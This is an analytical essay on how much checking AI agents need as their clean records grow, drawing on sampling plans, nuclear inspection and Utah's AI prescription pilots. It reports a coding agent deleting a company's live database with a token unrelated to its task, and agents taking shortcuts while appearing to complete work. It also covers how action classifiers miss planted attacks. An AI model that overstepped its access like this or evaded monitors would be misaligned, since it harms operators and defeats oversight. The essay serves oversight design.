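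The method is a poor fit for a language model deciding refunds. A single mishap proves that the system can fail, which removes all confidence that it is faultless. Bishop and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be very confident that complex control software relying on machine learning is faultless. They see more promise in simple safety monitors, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle approaching too fast. The retailer's equivalent is a few lines of code in the payment system that reject any refund above the limit. Engineers can check those lines thoroughly, so 92% confidence in them could be reasonable even if the same confidence in the agent would not be.

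Safe Autonomy (2022), a blog about self-driving vehicles, objects that expanding because of a clean record alone puts road users at undue risk, even when the developer initially believes that the system is probably perfect. It recommends expanding according to the safety case, the structured argument for why the system is safe. For the refund agent, the managers would have to explain what prevents a bad $500 payout before raising the limit, and treat the clean record as a test of that explanation. The objection seems right when the prior is little more than hope, but weaker when the prior rests on a simple mechanism that somebody has verified.

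### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the stakes by letting the system renew only drugs on a fixed list that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The list has about 190 drugs and leaves out controlled substances and injectables. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. The contract runs for 12 months, and either side may end it at any time.

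The pilot moves from full review towards autonomy in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone. The system then works alone and calls a clinician when its rules require it. But the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the first number as 250 patients, without dividing them by type of medicine. Fortune (2026) also gives 250 per group but describes the next stage as a check of 10% of cases.

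By the rule of three, 250 clean reviews put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.2%, or 1 in 83, if physicians catch every bad renewal. If they catch half, the bound is 1 in 42. Another 1,000 clean reviews would lower the bound to 1 in 417 with perfect reviewers. Doctronic told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a failure rate of 1.2%, 10,000 renewals would include 120 bad ones. Physicians can detect frequent errors by reviewing 250 renewals, but they cannot establish from that sample that the system is safe enough to renew a heart drug unsupervised.

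In the second Utah pilot, Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires its decisions to match a physician's in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A system could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which leaves a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% on its true disagreement rate. It could pass the second with nine, for a bound of about 1.6%. The first 250 requests all count equally, whatever the medicine. Under a stakes limit, a drug that can cause serious harm would need more reviews without a disagreement than one that rarely causes it.

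Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly so far. After about three months, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a practitioner still had to authorise every request. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although an outside team had found possible weaknesses to deliberate misuse. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). This is a fair defence of the first stage, since a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, but it does not apply to the later stages.

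Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The system declined or escalated the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

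The 97% figure uses a more lenient standard than it appears to, because a renewal counts against the system only if both physicians object. If each physician independently objected to 80% of bad renewals, both would object to only 64%. But the standard behind the first figure may be too strict, since physicians disagree among themselves. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

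The physicians also judged the renewals on the information the system had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, though some drugs on its list need regular blood tests. A reviewer who cannot see an abnormal test result will approve the same bad renewal as the system. Physicians could therefore catch almost none of these failures, however many cases they read.

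Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first stage. Nonalgorithmic, citing data KUER published in October, reports 2,317 requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 of the reviewed renewals, but Nonalgorithmic does not give the number reviewed. Thirteen would be about 0.6% of all requests or just over 2% of 600 completed renewals, and neither rate would count as a clean record. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to examine the company's figures and has removed one drug from the list.

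The wider programme has grown faster than the evidence from its first pilot. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed pilots by Legion and two more companies, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list and eventually write some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy who considers most of the current drugs low risk, warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger one. Each pilot may stay within its own limits while the total number of patients exposed rises, much as a growing fleet uses up its confidence horizon.

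### Why a record on small claims may not carry over to large ones

The stakes limit assumes that clean cases at one level of stakes are evidence about the next. This requires past and future cases to have the same mix of characteristics that affect whether a mishap occurs, as Bishop and colleagues state. A summer of safe driving is weak evidence about safety in winter, and large refund claims can likewise differ from small ones in characteristics that matter.

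People who want to exploit the agent may also wait. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who relies on information from a source that could be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake, because the target will then believe a lie when more is at stake. Until the enemy lies, its record is the same as an honest source's. A fraudster who discovers that the refund agent accepts a certain kind of forged receipt has a similar reason not to use one for a $50 claim, but to wait until the limit reaches $500.

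Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) concerns partners who may each prefer to betray the other, and who can raise the stakes of their relationship over time. Starting small limits the damage from an early betrayal and can expose an untrustworthy partner before much is at stake. But if the stakes rise too fast, that partner has a good reason to wait. Someone who could steal $50 today could steal $67 in a month if the limit grows by 1% a day. If the limit stays flat for a year, the same person gains nothing by waiting and is more likely to steal early, which puts the theft on record while the losses are small.

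Both models assume a partner who plans ahead, as fraudsters do, and neither is about machines. An AI model's low-stakes record can mislead even if it plans nothing, because the AI may handle unusual cases badly.

The retailer can avoid relying on the small claims by keeping a separate count for each size of claim. The agent would recommend a decision on every $500 claim, a clerk would make the decision, and only those claims would count towards the $500 limit. Suppose there are 20 such claims a day and clerks catch 90% of the agent's mistakes. Reaching the limit would take about 33,000 clean cases, or four and a half years. The retailer would do better to have a clerk keep deciding claims that rare, because reading 20 a day costs little. Even a long record of this kind could leave out fraud by people who wait until they know no clerk is checking.

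### The PocketOS deletion and unintended authority

A limit on stakes works only if managers know what the agent can do. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry records that the agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

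According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched the company's code and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains. Its founder, quoted in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), said the company would never have stored the token had it known the token could also delete live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, leaving PocketOS with a recoverable copy that was three months old.

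PocketOS's managers had delegated testing work, in which a mistake would normally waste an hour or two. The token raised L to the value of the company's live data. No one had decided on that increase, and no clean record had justified it. Delegating work to an agent that can search files and run commands gives it the authority of every credential it can reach. The stakes limit should therefore apply to the worst action the agent could take, even if its assigned task is harmless.

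Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but that the same command sent directly by a program took effect at once. The agent had sent the command directly, bypassing the delay. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way 11 days earlier, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to direct commands too.

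### Narrow credentials, reversible actions and spending caps

Narrow credentials limit which actions are possible. The refund agent's credential could allow it to pay money back to the original card, up to the limit, but not to do anything else, such as edit customer records or change the refund policy. daily.dev, summarising Railway's response, describes a new connection for agents that replaces long-lived tokens stored on disk with short-lived ones and asks for consent to specific permissions. A narrow credential helps only if the agent can't find a broader one, as happened at PocketOS, where the agent used a token the company had never meant it to use.

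Making an action reversible reduces the loss only from failures that someone notices in time. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent works very well for a live database, because customers complain within minutes when it disappears. A delay does much less for overpaid refunds. If the retailer holds each payment for 48 hours, but reviewers read only 5% of claims and catch half the overpayments in those, the delay prevents 2.5% of the losses from overpayments. Holding payments is worth the inconvenience to customers only if reviewers use the time to check claims.

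The retailer can keep human approval for actions that nobody can undo, however good the record is. This need not slow the agent much. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, a model classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. At that rate, the agent would need approval for about eight in every 1,000 actions, and the person approving them would have more time to read each request.

A spending cap limits the loss directly, but a cap on each claim does not limit the total loss when failures come in clusters. With a $500 limit and 1,000 claims a day, the retailer could lose up to $500,000 in a day without the agent breaking the limit. If genuine refunds rarely exceed $30,000 a day, a daily cap slightly above that would stop the agent early and bring the problem to someone's attention. The retailer also needs a cap per customer, or a fraudster could split one $500 claim into ten claims of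 $50. The payment system should enforce all these caps, so they still hold when the agent is wrong about what it may do.

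## Deciding how much to check and when

A cap on each claim limits the loss from one bad refund, but somebody still has to decide how many of the day's 1,000 claims to read, and which ones. Reading claims can stop bad decisions and can also show that the agent has got worse. As the agent improves, checking to stop bad decisions becomes less worthwhile because there are fewer to stop. Noticing that the agent has got worse takes about the same number of checks however good it has been.

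### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs c dollars, including the reviewer's time and any delay to the customer. It finds a failure with probability p × d, and if the reviewer can still stop the payment, it then saves L. The check pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $2, or about five minutes of a clerk's time, and reviewers catch half of the failures they read. If the model fails on 1 claim in 1,000, a check is worth its cost only on claims above $4,000. If it fails on 1 in 10,000, the threshold rises to $40,000.

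By this rule, the retailer should never have reviewed every $50 claim. Full review cost $2,000 a day and prevented about $45 a day in losses, even when reviewers caught nine failures in ten. A check by reviewers who catch half of failures is worth 2.5 cents, or about four seconds of the clerk's time, on a $50 claim with the original agent or a $500 claim with the improved one.

The rule bases checking on the failure rate, so a wrong estimate of that rate leads to the wrong amount of checking. A manager might take p straight from the review log, which shows only p × d. Multiplying by d again discounts for missed failures twice, which doubles the threshold in the $4,000 example to $8,000. If d falls because reviewers are inattentive, each check is worth less and the rule calls for fewer checks, though improving the reviewing may be the better response.

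Here p is the probability that the particular claim being checked is wrong, which can be far above the average. If one type of claim is wrong 1 time in 100, a $2 check on it is worth the cost when more than $400 is at stake. The main way to check efficiently is to find the types of claim that are most often wrong.

### How much checking catches a change

The cost rule leaves out what a clean check teaches. If p suddenly jumps to a higher rate p₁, perhaps because a supplier changes its invoices, the retailer wants to know within a certain number of days, D. With N claims a day, reviewers read f × N × D claims in that time, and each one reveals a failure with probability d × p₁. The chance that none of them does is about e^(−f × N × D × d × p₁). For a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, the exponent must be at least 3 in size, so

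f ≥ 3/(N × D × d × p₁)

Solving the rule of three for the amount of checking gives these figures, assuming 1,000 claims a day and a week to notice. The lower catch rate is the 13.6% that professional testers achieved when approving Claude Code's commands.

| Failure rate after the change, p₁ | Catch rate, d | Review fraction needed | Days needed at 50 claims a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 9% | 12 |
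| 1 in 100 | 0.136 | 32% | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 86% | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.136 | More than every claim | 441 |

The formula does not include the present failure rate. An agent that has failed once in a million cases needs as large a baseline as one that has failed once in a thousand, because the baseline guards against a change that the old record cannot rule out. When the failure rate is low, a single visible failure is also much better evidence that something has changed. If reviewers read 86 claims a day and catch half of failures, an agent that fails once in 1,000 claims sets off the alarm in about 26% of ordinary weeks, compared with 3% for one that fails once in 10,000.

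The failure rate can still affect the required number of checks through d. If reviewers catch a smaller share of failures because they rarely see any, the same baseline that was large enough last year may be too small now. In the table, a fall in d from 0.5 to 0.136 raises the required number of checks from 86 a day to 315.

The formula fixes the number of checks per day regardless of volume, so an agent that handles 100,000 claims a day also needs 86 checks, which is under 0.1% of its claims. But it would make a hundred times as many mistakes before anyone noticed. An agent that handles 20 claims a day cannot meet the standard, because even full review would take 30 days.

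Managers also have to choose D, and the stakes should influence that choice. If reviewers notice a share f × d of failures, the agent makes an average of 1/(f × d) failures for each one they notice, at a cost of L/(f × d). Let harmful changes arrive h times a day on average, and let n be the number of daily checks. Assuming that managers stop the agent at the first visible failure, the daily cost of checks and failures together is

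n × c + h × N × L/(n × d)

which is lowest when

n = √(h × N × L/(c × d))

With one harmful change a year, checks that cost $2 each and a catch rate of one half, the best number of checks is about 12 a day for $50 claims, 37 for $500 claims and 117 for $5,000 claims. Claims worth a hundred times as much therefore justify ten times as many checks. The best number doesn't depend on the failure rate before or after the change, because a worse change causes more failures per day but is also detected sooner. The weak point is h, the rate of harmful changes, which the retailer would have to guess from how often the model, the refund policy and the kinds of claims change.

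### Failures, dates, volume, stakes and chance

A check can follow a failure, a date, a number of cases, a high-stakes case or a random draw:

| What prompts the check | Example | Effect of a long clean record | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | Read every claim for a week after a visible failure | Checking stops | Silent failures prompt nothing |
| The calendar | Read a full day's claims once a month | None | A change can go unnoticed until the next date |
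| Volume | Read every twentieth claim | None | Anyone who works out the pattern can avoid it |
| Stakes | Read every claim above $500 | None, unless managers raise the threshold | Small claims go unread |
| Chance | Give each claim a 5% chance of review | None | Most of the rare, very large claims escape |

Under the traditional US rules, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or simulator training in between, even after years of safe flying. Many pilots never have an engine fail in service, but an examiner can stage a failure in a simulator and test skills that a clean flying record doesn't demonstrate.

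Periodic checks suit skills that fade slowly. When an agent can change overnight, spreading the same amount of checking over more days reveals the change sooner. Suppose the failure rate p jumps to 1 in 100 and reviewers catch half of the failures they read. If the retailer reads 1,000 claims on one day a month, it will almost certainly discover the change that day, but it will wait about 15 days on average for that day to arrive. Reading 33 random claims every day takes about the same work and reveals the first failure after about six days on average.

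Random selection also gives the only simple estimate of how often ordinary cases fail. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns at random, as well as those that look suspicious. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve how it picks suspicious returns. A retailer that reads only suspicious refunds will never find out whether its idea of "suspicious" has gone out of date. Random review also leaves fraudsters no time when they can be sure that no clerk is checking, although if clerks review 5% of refunds, fraudsters would still escape review 19 times out of 20.

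### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories have combined these approaches since 1943, when H. F. Dodge published a plan for inspecting goods on a production line. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the plan. The inspector checks every unit until i units in a row are free of defects, and then checks only a fraction f, however long the clean record grows. The first defect found brings back full inspection.

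For the refund agent, let i be 1,000 and f be 5%. A visible failure turns up in a checked claim with probability p × d. If Q = 1 − pd, the full-inspection stage lasts (1 − Q^i)/(pd × Q^i) claims on average and the sampling stage lasts 1/(f × pd). Weighting the two stages by their lengths gives the share of claims that reviewers read in the long run:

| Agent's failure rate | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.136 |
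|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 88.8% | 17.0% |

If the agent deteriorates to 1 failure in 100 claims, perfect reviewers end up reading almost every claim, and almost no failures get through. But when reviewers catch only 13.6% of the failures they read, runs of 1,000 apparently clean claims keep happening by luck, and the plan keeps going back to sampling. These reviewers read 17% of claims and stop about 2% of all failures.

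A sampling standard from ASTM (2011), a standards body, addresses this weakness with a "checking inspection", in which the supplier samples units its crew has already inspected in full to find out how well the crew inspects. A retailer could do the same by having a second person reread some of the claims reviewers passed.

Dodge also assumed a stable process, in which each unit is equally likely to be defective. With perfect reviewers and a stable agent, the plan above never lets through more than about 1 failure in 660 claims, whatever the agent's failure rate. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that a limit still exists for an unstable process, though it is higher. The worst case is an agent that makes no mistakes during full inspection and then fails on every claim once sampling begins. On average, 19 bad claims go through before a reviewer picks one,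 and another 1,000 good claims follow, so about 1 claim in 54 is an undetected failure. An agent is unlikely to behave like that by accident, but a fraudster who can tell when full inspection has ended might come fairly close.

### Inspecting nuclear plants with good ratings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives every nuclear plant a minimum, or baseline, amount of inspection, however well the plant performs, and adds inspections for plants with worse results. In the ratings for 2024, 85 of the country's 94 reactors reached the top category, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation's Nuclear Plants*, and each still received thousands of hours of baseline inspection.

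The extra inspections can work well. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how the owner of Arizona's Palo Verde plant blamed its first poor results on isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. The additional inspectors found several more such occurrences. The plant's rating kept falling until the owner replaced its senior managers and performance improved.

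Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had the opposite problem. In March 2002 its owner found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still contained the cooling water. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, concludes that the corrosion had probably been growing for several years. Throughout that time the NRC considered the owner a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. A month after the discovery, the NRC held a public meeting to present its assessment for the previous year, which placed Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country.

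UCS describes a loop much like the refund managers'. The NRC moved inspectors from Davis-Besse to plants with known problems, and the remaining inspectors found little, which seemed to confirm the plant's good rating. The NRC's own task force reported that inspectors spent significantly fewer hours at Davis-Besse in 1999 than at comparable plants in the region, and that inspector posts stayed vacant for long periods.

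The case is weaker evidence for a fixed baseline than it first appears. The low hours in 1999 came before the baseline programme began in April 2000, so they show what can happen without a minimum. But the corrosion then went undetected for almost two years under the programme. According to GAO, inspectors knew about boric acid deposits on the vessel head and air monitors clogged with the same material, but did not realise what they meant. In the formula, f was above zero but d was close to zero for this fault. More hours from the same inspectors might have turned up more signs of corrosion without the inspectors understanding them.

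A triggered check finally exposed the hole. Workers at another plant had found cracked tubes of the same kind, and the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner argued that its reactor was safe and won a delay until mid-February. A firm that uses the same AI model as many others could likewise learn more from the others' failures than from its own clean record, provided it doesn't use that record as a reason to delay checking.

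UCS also suspects that a shortage of inspectors influences the ratings. A bad finding obliges the NRC to inspect more, so managers with nobody to send have a reason to call the finding minor. UCS admits that its evidence is circumstantial and anecdotal, but any scheme in which a bad finding triggers more checking creates this incentive. A refund reviewer also has a reason to play down a failure if reporting it means that colleagues must read the next 1,000 claims.

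### Cutting the baseline after 25 good years

A minimum level of inspection that doesn't depend on each plant's record can still fall when the whole industry's record improves. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff proposed changes that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The agency was required by a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order to make oversight more efficient, and the staff argued that safety had improved enough to allow the cuts. Events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns by about half. The commissioners approved a version of the plan on 25 March 2026, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

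The NRC staff gave minor findings less weight than emergency shutdowns because a fall in minor findings can result from less inspection. Their number reached its low point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections resumed. An emergency shutdown is visible whether or not an inspector is present. This weighting makes the NRC's record much better evidence than the refund managers' log, but it is still weak evidence about slow, hidden damage of the kind at Davis-Besse, which can grow for years without causing a shutdown. The staff also acknowledged that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours the trends justify.

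The staff had wanted to abolish a regular team inspection of whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems, partly because the team had found nothing above the lowest level of significance in ten years. Crowell (2026), in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, objected that the staff had misunderstood the inspection's purpose, which is to establish confidence that the plant's own system works. He wanted inspectors from outside the site to keep doing it every three years. The commissioners agreed, and Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, describe the result as a team of two instead of four, looking at one area instead of four. Crowell seems right about the principle, because a baseline check is also meant to detect change, and a check for change normally finds nothing. Ten years without a serious finding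 would justify dropping the inspection if its only value were in the faults it caught.

The reforms also raise the threshold for recording a minor finding, so the count will fall even if the plants don't change. That fall would therefore not be evidence that further cuts are safe. Crowell asked the staff to decide by the end of 2026 how they would recognise harm from the combined changes. In September, a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) letter questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of its reforms.

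The 2026 cuts still leave every plant with a minimum level of inspection, and the NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each site. An earlier proposal would have gone further by reducing baseline inspections only at plants performing well. A speaker in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) called that a huge change to the programme's basic premise. It would also have brought back the conditions at Davis-Besse, where the plant's good reputation made it less likely that anyone would discover the reputation was no longer deserved.

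### Automated checkers

An automated check can cost so little that nobody needs to choose which cases to check. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and catches 89% of failures, and the agent fails on 1 in 10,000 claims, the check saves more than it costs on average for any claim above about $11. The retailer could run it on every claim, regardless of the agent's record.

The 89% comes from Anthropic's tests of auto mode, Claude Code's automated check. A classifier examines each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

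Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands in the experiment with paid testers, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. If d does not fall during a long clean run, the failure rate has one fewer way to affect the schedule given by the baseline formula. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, so the test gives little evidence about subtler failures.

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode's classifier would have helped very little in this test. The testers blocked only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which raises the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught. Some commands were apparently harder for both to catch, so the two checks were not independent.

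Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm the user had not asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Those percentages apply only to sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged each kind of session, and the comparison would mislead if the rates differed. For example, if the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Users also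 chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The result is consistent with the experiment, but on its own it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improved classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had withheld, so the gain did not come only from learning the examples. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

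The more worrying errors are those the checker shares with the agent. If both run on similar models, both may misread the same sentence in the refund policy, and the checker will then approve every claim the agent gets wrong for that reason. Suppose a quarter of failures are shared in this way and the checker catches 89% of the rest. It then catches 67% of all failures, and three-quarters of the ones it misses are shared. Running the same checker again will not find them. Testing it with obvious planted errors would not reveal the problem, because it is good at catching those. The retailer needs some claims read by a person, or at least by a very different model, with access to the policy and receipts themselves, not only the agent's account of them.

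The failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied support giving a checker the original evidence. In 88% of the runs that already contained evidence against the error, no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge which controls might have worked, but nobody tested them. The model judged that an independent reader of that evidence was among the controls that would have reached most of the errors. It judged that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, often because the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

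The original errors in those runs tended to come early, so a check about a fifth of the way through could save most of the wasted work in many of them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish setting limits before an agent starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing it afterwards. They base this on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where an agent could appear to have completed an analysis when it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. They argue that none of the three is enough alone. When an agent's actions can't be undone, an audit can only improve later runs.

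### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

A retailer can also use the agent's stated confidence to decide which claims people read. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review this approach needs to reach a target reliability. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a chosen percentage went to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time.

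They chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the combined work of the AI and the reviewer was at least 76% reliable, even at the lower end of the statistical margin. A selection of the results shows how little the accuracy of a system working alone says about the review it needs:

| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Qualified at 76% |
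|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, so no threshold worked short of reviewing everything. GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower end of its margin of error was 72.5%. A manager who went by the estimate alone would have approved it with the least review of any system.

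Chatrath and colleagues point out that differences between models at a single target are rough. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better confidence signal, yet it needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

The results depend heavily on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, no policy could exceed 90% reliability, and every system needed more than 90% review once the target reached 85%. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 76% with its chosen threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not. The study did not measure any reviewers' accuracy, and real reviewers would see a selection of the hardest cases.

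These systems also failed on about a quarter or a third of the questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent that fails once in 10,000 cases. Even a perfect run on the 375 test questions would only put an upper bound of 1 in 125 on the failure rate. In principle, sorting helps most when failures are rare. Suppose a signal flags 1% of correct refunds and 89% of wrong ones. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 113 flagged refunds is wrong. If reviewers catch half of failures, a $2 check is then worth its cost for flagged refunds above about $450, compared with $40,000 without the signal.

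Checking only the answers an agent is unsure about would miss many failures and make its record look better than its actual performance. In the half of the development questions where Sonnet 5 was most confident, it was still wrong 16% of the time, and that half contained about 30% of all its mistakes. Some of the random baseline checks therefore have to cover the cases where the agent is most confident.

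## Keeping reviewers able to catch rare failures

Every rule for scheduling checks depends on the catch rate d, which a retailer cannot read from its review log. Managers can estimate d by planting known errors among the real claims and counting how many the reviewers find. With planted errors, reviewers also see mistakes regularly, even when the agent makes hardly any.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

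To make a seeded error, the retailer can copy a claim that the agent decided correctly and change one detail so that the same decision is now wrong. It might move the purchase date outside the returns window or attach a receipt for a different product. The retailer puts the copy in a reviewer's queue like any other claim and records it as a seed in a list that reviewers can't see. After the reviewer decides, the software shows them that the claim was a seed and whether they caught the error, and removes it from the queue.

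If reviewers catch k of m seeds, the estimate of d is k/m. The two ends of a 95% interval for d are

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(m − k)/m + 0.96)) / (m + 3.84)

The table shows how slowly the interval narrows. Its last column gives the stakes limit for a month in which reviewers read all 30,000 claims and found no failure. The limit assumes a tolerable loss of five cents per claim and uses the lower end of the interval for d.

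| Seeds planted | Seeds caught | Estimate of d | 95% interval | Stakes limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% | $193 |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% | $251 |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% | $276 |

A reviewer who reads 50 claims a day, one of them a seeded error, needs more than three months to see 100 seeded errors. Pooling several reviewers' results is quicker, but the pooled catch rate can hide a reviewer who catches almost none.

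Seeding can also stop d from falling as the agent improves. If 2% of the claims in the queue are seeds and the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 of the rest, reviewers meet an error in 2.10% of claims. When the agent improves to 1 in 10,000, that share falls only to 2.01%. Without seeds, it would fall tenfold. So if reviewers' alertness depends on how often they meet errors, the retailer can control it almost entirely by setting the share of seeds.

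Seeding may make reviewers too suspicious. In the earlier bell-curve example, a reviewer using the threshold suited to $50 claims and 1 failure in 10,000 caught 61% of wrong decisions and queried about 1 correct decision in 10,000. A reviewer who behaves as though 2% of claims were wrong would catch 95% but query about 83 correct decisions in 10,000. At $5 per needless query, the extra catches are worth it only if a bad refund costs more than about $1,200. An abstract that Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* reports that false alarms rose in an extreme case, a simulated baggage search with targets in 98% of trials. For a retailer with small claims, learning d is a better reason to seed, and it takes only a few seeds.

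### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for years because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system, which many countries require. Software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness to whatever overlaps it. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was artificial. At many airports, European rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

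The hit rate was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. They asked 51 of its screeners to rate how realistic a sample of 600 of the images was. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In total, 34% had at least one of these problems. That share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed it in a bag.

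If screeners recognised and caught every image in that unrealistic third, their hit rate on the other images would be about 82%, so the official score would be only moderately too high. The true bias is probably smaller, because screeners rated the images after an hour's introduction to the possible flaws. Even then, when the rating form first asked whether an image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14%. But even a realistic projected gun may be easier to find than one that somebody has tried to hide, and real attacks are too rare for an airport to measure that difference.

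### Retraining with frequent targets

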